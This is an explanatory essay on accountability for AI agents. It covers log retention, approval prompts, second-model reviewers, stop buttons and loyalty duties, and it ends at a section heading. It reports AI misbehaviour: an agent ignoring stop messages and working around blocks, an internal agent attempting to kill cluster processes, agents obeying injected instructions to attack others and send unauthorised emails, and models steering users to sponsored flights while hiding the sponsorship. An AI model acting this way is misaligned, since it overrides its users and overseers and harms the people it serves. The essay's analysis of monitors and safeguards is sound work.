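The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to log events automatically. These include systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products. Under Article 12, the logs must help identify risks and let companies monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

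These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Maya's travel program would probably not count as high-risk, while an agent that screened job applicants would. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 mostly describes what logs are for and specifies their contents only for remote biometric identification. It does not require a hash chain or an identifier shared between companies. A deployer could comply and still be unable to match its log with a supplier's.

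### Records as surveillance

If Maya's employer had supplied the program, the record that helps her dispute the ticket would also show her manager when she worked and where she travelled. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines this side of record-keeping, building on Philip Agre's observation in the 1990s that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Once employees know what the computer measures, they adjust their behaviour. For example, office workers under attendance rules began tapping their entry cards and leaving, and Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

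Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The most common reason for keeping records, given by 74%, was to monitor or improve the system's performance. But 47% said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, more than the 31% who cited legal or regulatory compliance. Some respondents described colleagues who had become depressed or less focused, and one wrote of an "Orwellian feeling".

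Surveillance can also make the records worse. In the survey, 23 respondents reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described people changing data in bulk to meet performance targets and changing it back after the audit. A hash chain that logged every edit would expose those changes, but not instructions that an employee gave an agent outside the recorded channels.

Most respondents did not regard record-keeping as harmful. Fifty-eight said it had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. The survey covers algorithmic systems in general and relies on people's accounts of their own workplaces, so it cannot establish how often companies use agent logs against staff. But agent logs could be more intrusive than many of the records in the survey, because they may contain whole conversations and copies of whatever the agent read.

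### Deciding what to keep

Data protection law in many countries lets organizations record only what a stated purpose requires and keep it only as long as that purpose lasts. Companies often prefer to collect widely at first and cut back later, and Chappidi and colleagues warn that this may conflict with these principles. Only 18% of their respondents saw it as a concern that data might be reused.

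Keeping logs only briefly protects Maya's privacy but disadvantages her colleague. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. If the colleague's flight leaves in three months, a log kept for 30 days will be deleted before anyone discovers at the airport that the seat is missing. Even the AI Act's six-month minimum would be too short for a flight booked a year ahead.

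A better retention period would depend on when the affected person is likely to notice a problem. Shi and DiFranzo propose different retention rules for different kinds of action, and would keep the relevant evidence longer once a dispute begins. For a travel booking, the provider could keep the purchase and cancellation records until some weeks after departure, and delete records of the agent's unrelated browsing much sooner. Ezell and colleagues similarly favour longer retention where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases.

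Redacting private details can also remove evidence. In an attack like EchoLeak, the malicious email is part of someone's private correspondence, but an investigator has to read it to understand the attack. Chappidi and colleagues mention a police face-recognition system that deleted images of people it did not recognise. This protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

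Hash chains make deletion harder, because erasing Maya's name from an old entry would break the chain. Designers can avoid this by storing personal details separately and logging only a hash of those details combined with a secret random number. If the hash were computed from the details alone, someone could hash a list of likely names until one matched. The provider can later delete the details and the random number without breaking the chain. Anyone can still verify that the log is unaltered, without being able to recover the deleted details from it.

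Access rules let a company keep evidence while limiting who can see it. Maya's employer could keep the log of her trip for disputes and, as Chappidi and colleagues suggest, bar managers from using it to assess her work. It could also record each time someone opens the log. But if the provider alone decides who gets access, Maya has to ask the company she suspects for the evidence against it. An independent body could hold a copy and release the relevant entries after a complaint, though it would then have a detailed history of her travel.

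## Checking and stopping the agent while it acts

Maya could learn from a complete log that her program bought the $840 ticket at 9:06, but by the time she read it, the seller would have her money. Shi and DiFranzo point out that asking for consent at a checkpoint is too late if the agent has already made a payment, delivered a message or changed a record.

Acts that nobody can reliably undo most need a check beforehand. These include non-refundable payments, deletions without a backup, and sent messages or published posts, which people can copy before anyone retracts them. Accepting a seller's terms is easy to overlook because it costs nothing at the time, but it can commit the user to a subscription or to arbitration. Designers can make some of these acts reversible. If a mail service holds each message for a minute before sending it, or keeps deleted mail for thirty days, the agent can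 go ahead and the user can still change her mind.

Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and classed 0.8% as irreversible. One of Anthropic's own models classified the calls, and almost half of them came from software engineering. An agent that books travel would probably take irreversible actions more often.

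### A rule for when to ask

Every request for approval takes some of the user's time. The following rule is an illustration, not an established formula. The agent should ask when:

*chance the act is wrong × loss that nobody can undo × chance the reviewer notices > cost of asking*

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the program has picked the $840 ticket by mistake, which would cost Maya $240. If the program asks her to approve the purchase, she would notice the mistake 80% of the time, and the interruption takes attention worth $1 to her. Asking then saves her an expected 0.05 × $240 × 0.8 = $9.60, far more than $1. If she has clicked through so many requests that she notices only 5% of mistakes, the expected saving falls to $0.60, which is less than $1. Asking breaks even if she notices one in twelve mistakes, or about 8%.

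Removing a useless prompt does not make the purchase safe, because the expected loss without any check is still $12 per purchase. A better prompt might help, and so might a fixed spending limit, which works without anyone's attention. The $1 is also an underestimate if each needless request makes Maya less attentive to the next. The expected loss has to include losses to other people, because Maya loses nothing when the colleague's seat is cancelled.

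### How carefully people review

Much of the data on real approvals comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

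A better test is whether people refuse a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. At those rates, asking Maya would be worth $2.04 at first and $0.60 later under the rule above.

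Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with automatic review as the default for its individual and team subscribers. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage anything of their own.

People did better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. But sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, which left little time for habits to form, and the requests were in plain language. Some approvals may have reflected what people wanted, since 30 of 34 participants let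 the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

The information in the approval prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent later asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

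Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers a total of 960 such requests in four formats. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original instruction and a chronological log. When the format also stated the combined consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", they approved 24.2%. This further drop may be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference includes zero. Compared with the short description, this last format raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and lowered approval of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%.

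Shi and DiFranzo cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues that helps explain these results. It found that people may accept an AI system's recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. *Cognitive forcing* interrupts people to make them think before they accept a recommendation. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that it works only if the interruption doesn't become another habitual click. Asking Maya to type in the total price might prevent that habit, but a second "Are you sure?" button probably wouldn't.

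### Experience and autonomy

Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

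The Decoder, a technology news site, put more weight on how little the rate of intervention had risen. The data can't settle the question, because people may interrupt an agent for reasons other than safety. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

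Anthropic also argues that models could handle more autonomy than users give them, and that regulators should not require human approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in both claims, but its evidence that people stop reading prompts is a good reason not to rely on approval of every action. That method blocked the most overreach in Yan's sessions, but those sessions were short. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a provider could keep asking users to confirm non-refundable purchases however good its model becomes at choosing flights.

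### Five places for the check

The main designs differ in how often they interrupt Maya and in the errors they let through:

| Design | What Maya would have to approve | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | Each search, form and purchase | A bad purchase among dozens of harmless requests |
| Approval of a plan | "Search, choose a fare, book it" | Anything the plan omits, such as cancelling the seat |
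| Approval by risk | The purchase and the cancellation | A search that overlooked the $600 flight |
| Automatic review by a second model | Usually nothing | An act that the reviewer wrongly thinks she allowed |
| Later sampling | Nothing | Most single errors, and any loss that is already final |

Users often switch off the check that asks them to approve every step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command to run a script without showing what the script would do.

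People seem to read plans more carefully than individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of the requests. However, they may often reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they spot danger.

**Risk.** In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on simulated airline and retail customer service. They call an action *mutating* if it changes something outside the conversation, such as a booking. Mutating actions made up 14–18% of steps, but each extra or missing one, compared with a correct solution, was associated with 55–96% lower odds of success, depending on the model and the domain. For other actions, the reduction was 1–19%.

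SABER asks for confirmation only before actions that change something, which make up about one turn in six. Confirmation raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate on a corrected set of airline tasks from 58.0% to 68.7%. Reminding the model of the rules just before it acted worked almost as well (68.0%), and doing both raised the rate to 78.7%. Models that started with higher scores gained less, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with SABER on the corrected retail tasks.

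A language model played the customer who gave the approvals, and it could not get bored, so the results show what approval might achieve with an attentive user. SABER also executes the agent's next action directly after the customer answers, which prevents endless prompting but could let a revised action through unchecked. Hossain and colleagues' design avoids this risk by tying approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of them changes.

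Users can also sort actions by risk themselves. One group in Yan's experiment set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. This group blocked 97 of 245 unrequested actions (39.6%), the worst result of the three designs. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment does not show why this one did worst.

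**Automatic review.** *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes screening by risk as the only approach that promises both security and few interruptions, but reports no product that used it. Anthropic's auto mode arguably uses it. Fixed rules allow some actions, such as reading files. For the rest, a second model makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, and reasons at greater length only if it first decides to block.

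This reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in Anthropic's experiment. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic reports that the reviewer missed 17% of cases in an earlier test, which used 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

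An auditor who checks a random tenth of an agent's completed bookings has only a 10% chance of examining any particular bad one. If the agent has made the same error in 20 bookings, the chance of finding at least one is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Sampling is therefore good at finding patterns, such as a preference for sellers that pay commission. Teams may skip reviewing finished work, however. In a small sample from May and June 2026, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44.3% of 230 accepted code changes by agents had no human reviewer on GitHub.

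### When the checker resembles the agent

A second model adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose Maya's program gets 5 bookings in 100 wrong. If a reviewer catches 90% of errors whatever their cause, only 0.5 bad bookings in 100 get through. But if four of the five errors come from misreading "at most", and the reviewer misreads it in the same way, it passes all four and catches 90% of the remaining error, which leaves 4.1 bad bookings in 100. Two copies of the same model are the obvious case, but different models from one developer may also make some of the same mistakes, since they may share training data and methods.

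A reviewer that shares the agent's context can also be misled by what the agent writes. If the agent writes that no suitable flight was available for $600, a reviewer that relies on this statement will probably approve the $840 ticket. Anthropic therefore shows the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and hides the agent's own messages and the output of its tools. Hiding the messages stops the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and hiding the tool output keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at catching unrequested actions when it could see this material.

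Hiding the material also prevents the reviewer from checking facts. The reviewer could compare $840 with Maya's limit but would not see the list of offers. If the program bought a $600 ticket from a partner seller when a suitable one cost $450, the reviewer would not notice the cheaper option.

Using the same provider for the agent and its reviewer creates a conflict of interest, because a company that earns commissions could instruct both to accept partner sellers. A reviewer from another company would help only if it also had its own source of information about the offers.

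Sometimes the best check is a fixed rule rather than a language model. A card issuer, for example, can compare a price with a limit without interpreting text, so it can't misread any. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which files were used to produce which others. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor also blocks an action if the evidence is incomplete. But it needs a clear rule to enforce, and a requirement such as "a suitable flight" is hard to express as one.

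### What a stop button has to do

An effective stop button makes the harness refuse all further tool calls. One that only sends the model another message would not have helped Summer Yue, whose agent ignored such messages. The button also has to cancel the agent's credentials in case another program has them, halt subagents and scheduled tasks, and work from whatever device the user has at hand.

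A stop button helps only if the user has time to press it. If an agent deletes five messages a second and its user takes 40 seconds to react, 200 messages are gone. Limiting the agent to one deletion every ten seconds would reduce the loss to four. However, some commands do all their damage at once. Anthropic reports that one of its internal agents tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and that automatic review flagged the command before it ran. A person watching the screen could hardly have reacted in time.

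*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to do the task after a refusal. The new way may be safer, but it may also bypass the user's decision. Auto mode instructs the agent not to work around a block, and it hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is available, it ends the process.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do harm. If Maya halts the program after it has cancelled her old flight but before it has booked the new one, she has no flight. The harness should therefore show her which actions are complete and which are still uncertain, so she can finish the task or undo it.

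### When an approval deserves weight

A human approver may do little except take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, even with little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the companies behind it.

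The approval experiments show how this could happen with agents. In Yan's experiment, participants who set standing rules had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. In Anthropic's test, 910 people approved a dangerous command. If approving an action were enough to make the user responsible for it, nearly all of these failures would be the users' fault, even though the companies that design approval prompts know how often people miss things.

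Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an act before it does harm. Maya would need to see the full price, the refund terms and the cheaper alternative. Her refusal would have to block the purchase, and the fare would have to stay available while she decided.

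The evidence on fatigue suggests adding reviewers' attention to that list. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one person can supervise without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds per decision. At that rate, a person working without a break could review about 110 requests an hour. An employer that sends an employee 300 an hour has chosen not to have them properly reviewed, and it should answer for the result.

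Providers can also measure users' attention by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that users ought to refuse. If users refuse only 5% of these, an approval is weak evidence that they agreed to anything. But if Maya's only request of the day had been "$840, non-refundable, suitable flight available for $600" and she had approved it, the extra $240 would have been her own decision.

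## Keeping the agent loyal to its user

Suppose Maya's program had kept to her $600 limit. It had found two suitable flights, for $450 and $600, and bought the $600 one because that seller pays the provider a commission. The purchase would have been within the mandate, the token valid and the log accurate. Maya might even have approved it if the prompt had shown her only the $600 fare.

A human travel agent who did this in secret would breach the duty of loyalty. The agent could have to hand over the commission ($80 in Maya's original booking) and also compensate her for her loss ($240).

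### How an obedient agent can serve someone else

A commission can influence the result before the model chooses anything. If the provider's ranking rules put partner sellers at the top, the model may follow Maya's instructions faithfully but choose from a list that already favours those sellers. The provider can also put a preference into the model's standing instructions, which users normally don't see.

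Agents can get search results from tools run by companies other than the provider or the model developer, and those companies can insert paid results. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined 101,363 publicly accessible tool servers and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected carried an explicit sponsored label. They could not look behind logins, so advertising may be more common, and they did not verify that anyone was paid. Still, an agent that receives an unlabelled ad may pass it on as an ordinary result without its provider knowing.

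An agent may favour its maker's products even when no commission is involved, which is called self-preferencing. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests in which coding agents could choose whose AI software to build into a program. Claude used Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's nearly always. When the testers said that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. This could happen without either company ordering it, since a model may have seen more of its maker's code in training, but the effect on the user is the same.

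An agent's knowledge of its user is valuable too. A provider could use Maya's travel history for advertising, or her agent could give away her bargaining position. Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When Agents Shop for You* that sellers can infer from an agent's description of a buyer how much she would pay. If the agent mentions that Maya is a consultant who has to arrive by Monday morning, the seller has little reason to offer a discount.

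Finally, a seller could plant instructions on its page for agents to choose its fare. Cheong and colleagues recount that in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory, agents obeyed instructions an outsider had put into an editable rules document, then attacked other agents and sent unauthorised emails. Developers try to prevent this by training models to rank instructions by their source. But this training also ranks the provider's instructions above the user's, which is why a hidden request to favour a sponsor works, as Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Just Ask for a Table*.

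### Amazon's shopping agents

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses Amazon as its main example of a conflict of interest. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products Amazon doesn't sell from other companies' websites while the customer stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made this part of "Alexa for Shopping", which uses a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend and buy products. According to the brief, Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising deals affect the recommendations.

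That much is documented, but Genasci Smith and colleagues infer the rest from Amazon's incentives to keep customers in the app, collect data on what they buy from competitors, and perhaps steer them towards its advertisers. They cite no case in which the agent steered anyone. Amazon also has a reason not to steer customers, since those who found out might stop using the agent.

The same caution applies to Maya's provider, whose $80 commission is a motive for steering her but not proof of it.

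### Twenty-three models with a sponsor

The best-known experiment on this problem, from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), had 23 models play an assistant on a flight-booking website. Each model was given hidden instructions to prioritise or favour three sponsoring airlines, picked at random, or to guide customers towards them. These were suggestions rather than orders, so the model had some freedom to put the customer first.

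In the main test, a customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai. The model was given a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500–699 on a similar schedule. The sponsored flight cost 1.7 to 3 times as much, so Wu and colleagues understate the difference when they call it almost twice as expensive. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer.

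Their framework has seven situations in which the interests of user and company diverge. It draws on American advertising rules and on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, such as being truthful, relevant and clear. Further tests covered the other six situations, with these results:

| Situation | Conduct that favours the company | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
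| Customer asks for a recommendation | Recommends the dearer sponsored flight | Over 50% in 18 of 23 models; Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28% |
| Customer asks to book an unsponsored airline | Brings up the sponsored flight anyway | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 81–94% |
| Model describes both flights | Presents the sponsored one more favourably | Grok 4.1 Fast 93–97%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0–4% |
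| Model mentions the sponsored flight | Conceals the sponsorship | 65% on average; Claude 4.5 Opus 95–100% |
| Sponsored flight has a drawback, its price | Conceals the price | 21% on average, but near zero in many newer models |
| User asks for help with a maths problem | Adds a recommendation for a sponsored study service | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Gemini 3 Pro 39%, Claude 4.5 Opus 25%, GPT-5.1 0% |
| User is short of money | Suggests a sponsored payday lender | Claude 4.5 Opus 0–1%; at least 60% in the other models tested |

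No model did well throughout. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a payday lender, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left out the study services and suggested the lenders. The models told no detectable lies about the flights, so a regulator who looked only for false statements would have found nothing. Some of the paper's figures conflict. For example, Claude 4.5 Opus raised the sponsored flight with 28–50% of customers who had asked for another airline according to the text, but 56–90% according to the table.

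The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers with high-status jobs, such as neurosurgeons (64.1% of the time), than to customers such as fast-food workers (48.6%). When the models reasoned before answering, the rate rose by 17.5 percentage points for the first group and fell by 9 points for the second, though that drop could be due to chance.

To separate the customer's interest from the company's, Wu and colleagues then told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn. They fitted this formula to the choices:

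*P*(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ) / *w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ)

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, *w* is the customer's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The function σ converts the total into a probability. α is the model's default leaning, β is its sensitivity to the extra cost relative to the customer's wealth, and γ is its sensitivity to the company's earnings. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but less consistently to the commission.

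Maier and colleagues repeated this test on GPT-3.5, with a similar result. The model's choices hardly changed when the commission rose from 1% to 20%, but it was 78 to 80 percentage points more likely to recommend the sponsored flight when the customer's wealth rose from $500 to $200,000. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the result suggests that the request to favour a sponsor can matter more than the amount the sponsor pays.

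They also ran the main test on ten openly available models, which recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. That figure depends on which language model classified the replies. Two other classifiers put the rate for the same replies at 65% and 71%, so small differences between models in either study may mean little.

Providers can correct some of this with a better instruction, but not reliably. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time.

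### From a laboratory prompt to a product

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models followed the website's instructions, which is usually a good thing. It adds that the researchers equated the best flight with the cheapest, though a wealthy traveller might gladly pay more for a better airline.

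The objection about price is only partly right. The sponsors were picked at random, so the more expensive flight was often not on the better airline. But the sponsored flight was also the more expensive one in every trial, so we can't tell from the rates how often a model would have recommended an expensive flight to a neurosurgeon if no flight had been sponsored.

The blog is right that the experiment does not show ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok steering their users. The researchers wrote the instructions, and no company is known to use them. Products also have search tools, memory and policies that the experiment left out. An audit that Pouryousef and colleagues cite found that ChatGPT displays its ads below the answer and separate from it, which differs from asking the model to promote a sponsor. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

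An assistant on an airline's or travel site's own pages arguably works for the site, and customers may expect it to promote things, as a shop assistant would. Maya's program, however, presents itself as working for her. The experiment does show that a provider could exploit that trust with one sentence of hidden instructions, which most of the tested models would often follow.

### A duty on the companies behind the agent

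Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a legal duty of loyalty for developers (the companies that train the models) and deployers (the companies that offer the agents to users, such as the provider in Maya's case). The duty would include at least four obligations.

These companies would have to disclose any commercial relationship that could materially influence the agent, including referral fees and revenue sharing, so Maya would learn about the $80. Guidelines from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, already call for similar disclosures in endorsements, though it is unclear how regulators will apply them to agents.

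Providers would also have to keep the agent from steering users towards the providers' own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. This would cover the purchase of a $600 ticket instead of a $450 one, even if the provider had mentioned its commission somewhere in the terms. A federal bill, the AI AGENT Act, contains a similar prohibition.

A company could use data from its agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. The brief compares unauthorized use to a lawyer trading shares on a client's confidential information, which is a breach even if the client loses nothing. Under such a rule, Amazon would need the user's consent before using data that "Buy for Me" collects about a competitor's prices to set its own. The brief does not claim that Amazon does this.

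Finally, the agent would need the user's express consent for certain high-stakes acts and for acts in sensitive areas such as financial services. Genasci Smith and colleagues do not want people to approve everything, since that would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The consent requirement would give Maya little protection if the approval prompt left out the $450 flight.

The brief places the duty of loyalty on companies because nobody could enforce it against software, which has no legal personality or assets. Existing agency law requires the principal to control the agent. Maya does not control the provider, so courts would probably not find that it owes her loyalty under that law, and Congress would have to create the duty by statute.

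Making both companies responsible is difficult because a model developer may supply thousands of businesses and know nothing about their commissions, a problem the brief does not resolve. Wu and colleagues want to hold websites accountable as well as the model's developer, because most models respond to websites' instructions. This suggests that the provider is responsible for an undisclosed commission. The developer's responsibility is clearer when a model keeps favouring sponsors after the provider has told it not to.

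The proposed duty would apply only while an agent acts with authority that a user has delegated. It would start in sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties, so it would probably not cover a travel program like Maya's at first.

### The case against

The idea that technology companies should owe their users loyalty is older than AI agents. In 2015 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of a financial adviser. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company dependent on advertising income has interests deeply at odds with those of its users, while a doctor's interests don't normally conflict with a patient's in this way. They argued that a duty of loyalty would therefore either forbid the company's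 business or mean very little. They also worried that the proposal would distract from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies.

Cheong and colleagues answer part of this. A social network serves millions of people with competing interests and rarely carries out a task for any one of them. An AI agent carries out particular tasks for a particular person, so the analogy with a broker is much closer. But the conflict over money remains. If Maya's program is free and earns its money from commissions, its provider has the same problem as the advertising companies that Khan and Pozen had in mind. The provider could instead charge Maya a fee or take the same commission from every seller, though a percentage commission would still give it a reason to prefer expensive tickets.

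Khan and Pozen also pointed out that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who might prefer to keep the $80. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that healthcare and financial companies manage both kinds of duty, and that the duty to a patient or client sometimes comes first. A statute would also limit what directors may do for shareholders, since directors have no duty to break the law for profit. They would still be tempted to break it, so the statute would have to be enforced.

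Another objection is that nobody can define the user's "best interest". The $450 flight might have a five-hour layover that Maya would pay $150 to avoid. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* expects companies to argue that loyalty is too complex to specify, and responds that if they can't make their agents act in good faith, they have made a case against deploying them. That goes too far, because human brokers also make judgements that outsiders can't easily assess, and the law restricts their conflicts of interest rather than banning them. A rule against letting commissions affect the ranking would work in the same way, and a court could apply it without deciding whether avoiding a layover is worth $150.

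Loyalty also needs limits. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of Cheong and colleagues' paper, warns that an agent with undivided loyalty would carry out harmful or illegal orders. It also notes that providers' terms of service often cap liability or require arbitration, so a statute would have to stop companies from contracting out of the duty.

### Would disclosure and competition be enough?

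A lighter approach would be to require disclosure and let users choose. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) predicts that people will prefer agents that don't show them advertisements, which would reward loyal providers. Maier and colleagues expect comparison services to do for AI assistants what Skyscanner and Kayak did for airfares. No assistant can overcharge informed users for long if they can check another source for a fraction of a cent.

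They also found that users could defend themselves by asking the assistant to list all the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. This cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten open models. The paper's title credits the table, but the request also told the model to choose by price. Without the table, asking for the cheapest acceptable flight still cut the rate to 2.4%. Either request works only if the cheaper flight reaches the model, and a provider could filter it out beforehand.

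Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative to switch to. Users also don't see the options that the agent rejected. Competition has the same weakness, because Maya can't leave a provider over a $450 flight she never heard about. If the model has to pass on the disclosure, it may not reach the user at all, since the tested models often left the sponsorship out. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose attaching to each paid result a label that the user's software would display whatever the model wrote.

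Payday loans are the hardest case for the lighter approach of user education and comparison services. Maier and colleagues otherwise favour both, but accept that neither protects someone in financial distress who takes the first loan suggested.

### Testing for loyalty

Rerunning a request with and without the commission can help explain a single purchase, and the same method can measure how much a program steers its users in general. In such a paired test, the tester saves a list of offers and compares how often the program picks the partner seller in each version:

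*steering effect* = *share choosing the partner with the commission* − *share without it*

Suppose Maya's program picks the partner's ticket in 60 of 200 runs with the commission and in 24 of 200 without it. The effect is 30% − 12% = 18 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. If the partner's ticket costs $240 more, steering costs customers an average of 0.18 × $240, or about $43 per booking. A test needs many runs because with only 20 of each kind and the same percentages, the margin of error would be about 25 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

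A tester checking whether a commission sways the program has to compare its behavior with and without the whole arrangement, including hidden instructions and ranking rules that mention partners. If the program behaves like GPT-3.5 did, just cutting the rate from 20% to 1% will change almost nothing, and the program will look loyal even if it isn't.

Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that shopping agents are least likely to inspect offers in the middle of a list, so the order of offers can affect a test's result. Testers would normally prevent this by keeping the order the same in both versions, but a fixed order would hide the bias if the provider favours partners by moving them up the list. One test should therefore give the model a fixed list, and another should run the complete product and let it build its own list.

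The test should also vary the customer, because a program that steers only wealthy customers could have a small average effect and still cost those customers a great deal.

Even a careful paired test detects only the influence that the tester switches off. It would miss a model whose training biased it towards its maker's products, because both versions would have the same bias. It would also miss a seller that raises its price after learning about Maya's deadline, and text planted on a page that wasn't among the saved offers. A provider that recognised the test could also make its program behave well until the test ended.

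An outside tester can avoid being recognised by booking as an ordinary customer, but usually can't turn off the commission. The tester can instead compare cases where the partner's ticket costs more with cases where another seller's ticket costs more by the same amount. If the program often buys the more expensive ticket from partners but hardly ever from other sellers, and the flights are otherwise similar, the commission is a likely explanation. The tester would first have to know which sellers pay commission, and the provider can keep that secret unless it has a duty to disclose it.

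## Protecting people other than the user

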